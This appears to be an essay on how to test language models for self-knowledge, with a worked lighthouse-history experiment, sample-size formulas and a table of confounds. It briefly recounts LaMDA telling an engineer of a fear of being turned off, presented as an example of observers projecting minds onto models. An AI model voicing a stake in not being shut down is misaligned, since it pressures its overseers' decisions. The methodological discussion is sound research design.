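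Philosophers have long asked how anyone can know that other people are conscious. In *The Problem of Other AI Minds*, Babic and Wilson (2026) argue that even if the main answers work for people and some animals, they are unlikely to work for AI systems. A test of self-knowledge raises a smaller version of the same question, because what a pass means in animals depends partly on facts about animals.

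The mark test depends on the subject having a body it can feel and move, and being able to learn over days what a mirror does. A chatbot has no body and normally no memory beyond the conversation. Showing it a screenshot of its chat is therefore a new test, and researchers can't apply Gallup's interpretation of the mark test to it. They have to show what passing the new test requires.

The opt-out test carries over better, because Hampton's comparison of chosen and compulsory tests works the same way for any subject that answers questions. But his other controls addressed explanations plausible for a monkey, such as learning which pictures were hard. A language model could also have learned from its training data what people usually find hard, and changing the pictures daily would not rule that out.

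### Which self?

Khadangi (2026) points out in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* that "I" in a chatbot's reply could refer to the model, the service a company sells, a character or a single session. For tests of self-knowledge, the most important candidates are the weights, the conversation and the assistant character. The weights are the network's trained parameters, and thousands of conversations can use copies of them at once.

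Whether an answer is right can depend on what "you" refers to. When Llama played a pirate and wrote summaries, the ordinary Assistant usually denied having written them. That denial is wrong if "you" means the weights, which produced both voices, but right if it means the Assistant. In a test with a prefill, "Did you write that?" is about what happened in the current conversation. Researchers who ask a model how it would answer a question in some other conversation are treating the weights, under a particular set of instructions, as the self.

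*A Turing Test for Self-Awareness* defines the self as whatever produced the words, regardless of the label beside them. It illustrates self-awareness with Oedipus, who first thinks a prophecy is about the son of Laius and Jocasta, and only later realises that he is that son. A model could similarly know a lot about a product called GPT-5 without connecting any of it to the system now answering.

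Birch has argued that chatbot users suffer from a "persisting interlocutor illusion", the impression that there is one lasting partner on the other side of the conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* disputes his claim that a language model cannot be such a partner. Researchers can run a test without settling this dispute, but they have to say which self they mean and keep the rest of the setup the same throughout. For example, a model may be able to solve some problems only when it writes out its reasoning. If researchers measure its ability with reasoning on and ask for its self-assessment with reasoning off, they may mark an accurate self-assessment wrong.

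### What the observer adds

In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine leaked his conversations with LaMDA, an early language model that had told him about a deep fear of being turned off. He had come to believe it was sentient. Google called his claims wholly unfounded and fired him for breaking its data security policies.

Khadangi says a reader might come to such a belief through what he calls human projective introspection. People use their own experience of dread to make sense of a sentence about dread, so the feeling that makes the sentence convincing comes partly from the reader. Language models are especially likely to provoke this because they learned from people's descriptions of their inner lives. The effect seems to be common. Ackerman cites surveys suggesting that 20% to 30% of users believe language models are sentient, and Khadangi cites a 2024 study in which people attributed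 more experience to ChatGPT the more often they used it.

Psychologists have made a similar mistake about apes. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, recount how researchers in the 1960s and 1970s tried to teach chimpanzees and gorillas to use sign language or tokens. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, or signed first about the water and then about the bird. Her trainers raised her like a child, and researchers in the field mostly recorded the most impressive behavior they saw without calculating how often it would occur by chance.

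The psychologist Herb Terrace, who was at first enthusiastic about ape signing, documented every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers. When he reviewed the videos, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping its hoof, had relied on the same kind of help from its trainer. Nim's "sentence" of 16 signs was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Summerfield and colleagues say that earlier researchers had failed to state a null hypothesis, such as that the apes signed almost at random until they got what they wanted.

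Khadangi's argument is a good reason to distrust transcripts, because a reader has to interpret them. It has much less force against controlled results. If a program compares the letter a model chose with an answer key, the researchers' sympathy for the model can't raise its score. Khadangi accepts that a first-person report can be powerful evidence under suitable background assumptions, but he objects to treating a fluent performance as enough.

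Researchers can still influence the results of a controlled experiment, or how those results are interpreted. If they ask for "mirror evidence" in a prompt, they hint at the answer, much as Nim's trainers did. They may also publish only the most striking of hundreds of transcripts, or call a score "self-recognition" when a less striking name would fit equally well.

### A test from start to finish

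Suppose researchers want to know whether a model knows its own gaps in lighthouse history, a subject no such test has covered. They first write down a falsifiable claim: when this version of the model sees two questions about the same lighthouse, with written reasoning turned off, it can tell which one it will get right, and can do so more accurately than an outsider who has studied its record.

The researchers write their own questions from old records, so that the model can't have seen them in an existing quiz. For each lighthouse, they ask what year it was first lit and what year it stopped needing a keeper. The model answers each question ten times in separate conversations. They keep a lighthouse only if the model gets one year right at least nine times and the other wrong at least nine times.

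Each pair of questions is about one lighthouse, and both answers are years, so the model can't use the lighthouse's fame or the type of answer to tell which question it can answer. The model might still do well by always choosing the year of first lighting, if that is usually the better-known fact. To prevent this, the researchers keep equal numbers of lighthouses for which the model knows only the year of first lighting and lighthouses for which it knows only the other year. They may have to discard most of their questions to do this.

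The model then sees each pair in a new conversation and gives the letter of the question it is more likely to answer correctly. The researchers put the known question first in half of the pairs. The model must choose one question, so a general tendency to overstate or understate its knowledge can't lead it to claim both answers or neither. The researchers turn off written reasoning so that the model can't try answering both questions before it chooses.

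As one control, the researchers show the model the same pairs and ask which question a capable AI assistant would be more likely to get right. If its choices are just as accurate, it may be relying on general knowledge of AI assistants. But it may also be checking its own memory and assuming that other assistants are similar, so this control alone can't show which it is doing.

For the outside predictor, the researchers use another model of similar ability. They give it the first model's answers to several hundred other lighthouse questions, marked right or wrong, and ask it to predict the first model's result on each pair. If it predicts those results as well as the first model does, the test gives no evidence of privileged access. The researchers also swap the two models' roles, in case the first is better at predicting any model.

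The testers then remove the evidence, as the designers of the cube task did when they took away the mirror. They replace every lighthouse's name with "a lighthouse", so the model has no particular fact to recall and should score about 50%. If it scores 60%, the questions or their order contain another clue to the answer.

A low score in the main test also needs a control, since the model may have misunderstood the task. Researchers can add pairs of questions in which the prompt supplies the answer to one. A model that doesn't choose that question is failing for some reason other than a lack of self-knowledge.

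Finally, they fix the analysis before they see the results. Blandfort and Pawar chose their prompts on one part of their data, specified their claims, and then ran the chosen prompts once on a separate part. The lighthouse researchers could set aside 50 pairs for trying out different wordings. If they instead tried 20 wordings on the test pairs and reported the best, a model that guessed would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of passing the usual 5% threshold at least once, if the results were independent. They should also decide beforehand how to count refusals, for example as wrong choices.

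### How many pairs are enough?

Fifty pairs would be too few. If the model chose correctly in 30 of them, its score would be 60%, but the uncertainty would be large. The Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate a 95% interval for a proportion, gives:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the score (0.6), n is the number of pairs (50) and z is 1.96. The interval runs from about 46% to 72%, so the model might have been guessing.

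To distinguish a true rate of 60% from guessing, the researchers need about:

n = ((1.96√(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84√(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 194 pairs

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the ability if the model has it.

Beating an outsider requires more data than beating chance, because the outsider's score is also uncertain. When both predictors judge the same pairs, the number needed is about:

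n = ((1.96√D + 0.84√(D − d²)) / d)²

D is the share of pairs on which either the model or the outsider is right, but not both, and d is the gap between their scores. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time and the outsider 50%, and their mistakes are unrelated. D is then 0.5, and the researchers need about 390 pairs. If the outsider is instead right 55% of the time, they need about 1,500. Repeating the same pairs can't replace adding new lighthouses, because a model tends to give similar answers each time it sees the same pair.

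The researchers might therefore use 400 pairs and state in advance that they expect a gap of at least ten percentage points. If the model scored 60% and the outsider 50%, with a score near 50% when the names were missing, the result would support their claim. If both predictors scored 60%, the model's general record on lighthouse questions would be enough to explain its success.

The following table lists the main confounds, a control for each, and the result that would show the confound at work.

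| Confound | Control | What a failed control looks like |
|---|---|---|
| The model has memorised accounts of the test | New items, with answers that vary at random | It passes the published version but is at chance on the new items |
| Trained modesty or denial | A forced choice between two options | It denies everything when asked directly but chooses well between pairs |
| General knowledge of AI assistants | The same question about AI assistants in general | The general answers are just as accurate |
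| Questions that look hard to anyone | An outside predictor with the model's record | The outsider predicts the model equally well |
| Other clues in the set-up | Removing the mirror, the name or other key evidence | The model still scores above chance |
| Speaker labels | Hiding or swapping the labels | The model's answer follows the label |
| The model's own text is better | Pairs in which its own text is worse | It picks the better text every time |
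| Solving the task before predicting success | Turning off written reasoning | Its accuracy disappears |
| The observer's interpretation | Scoring by a program, or by people who don't know the condition | The effect appears only when scorers know the condition |
| Misunderstanding the task | Trials with an obvious right answer | The model fails those too |
| Luck | A sample size and analysis fixed in advance | The 95% interval for the gap includes zero |
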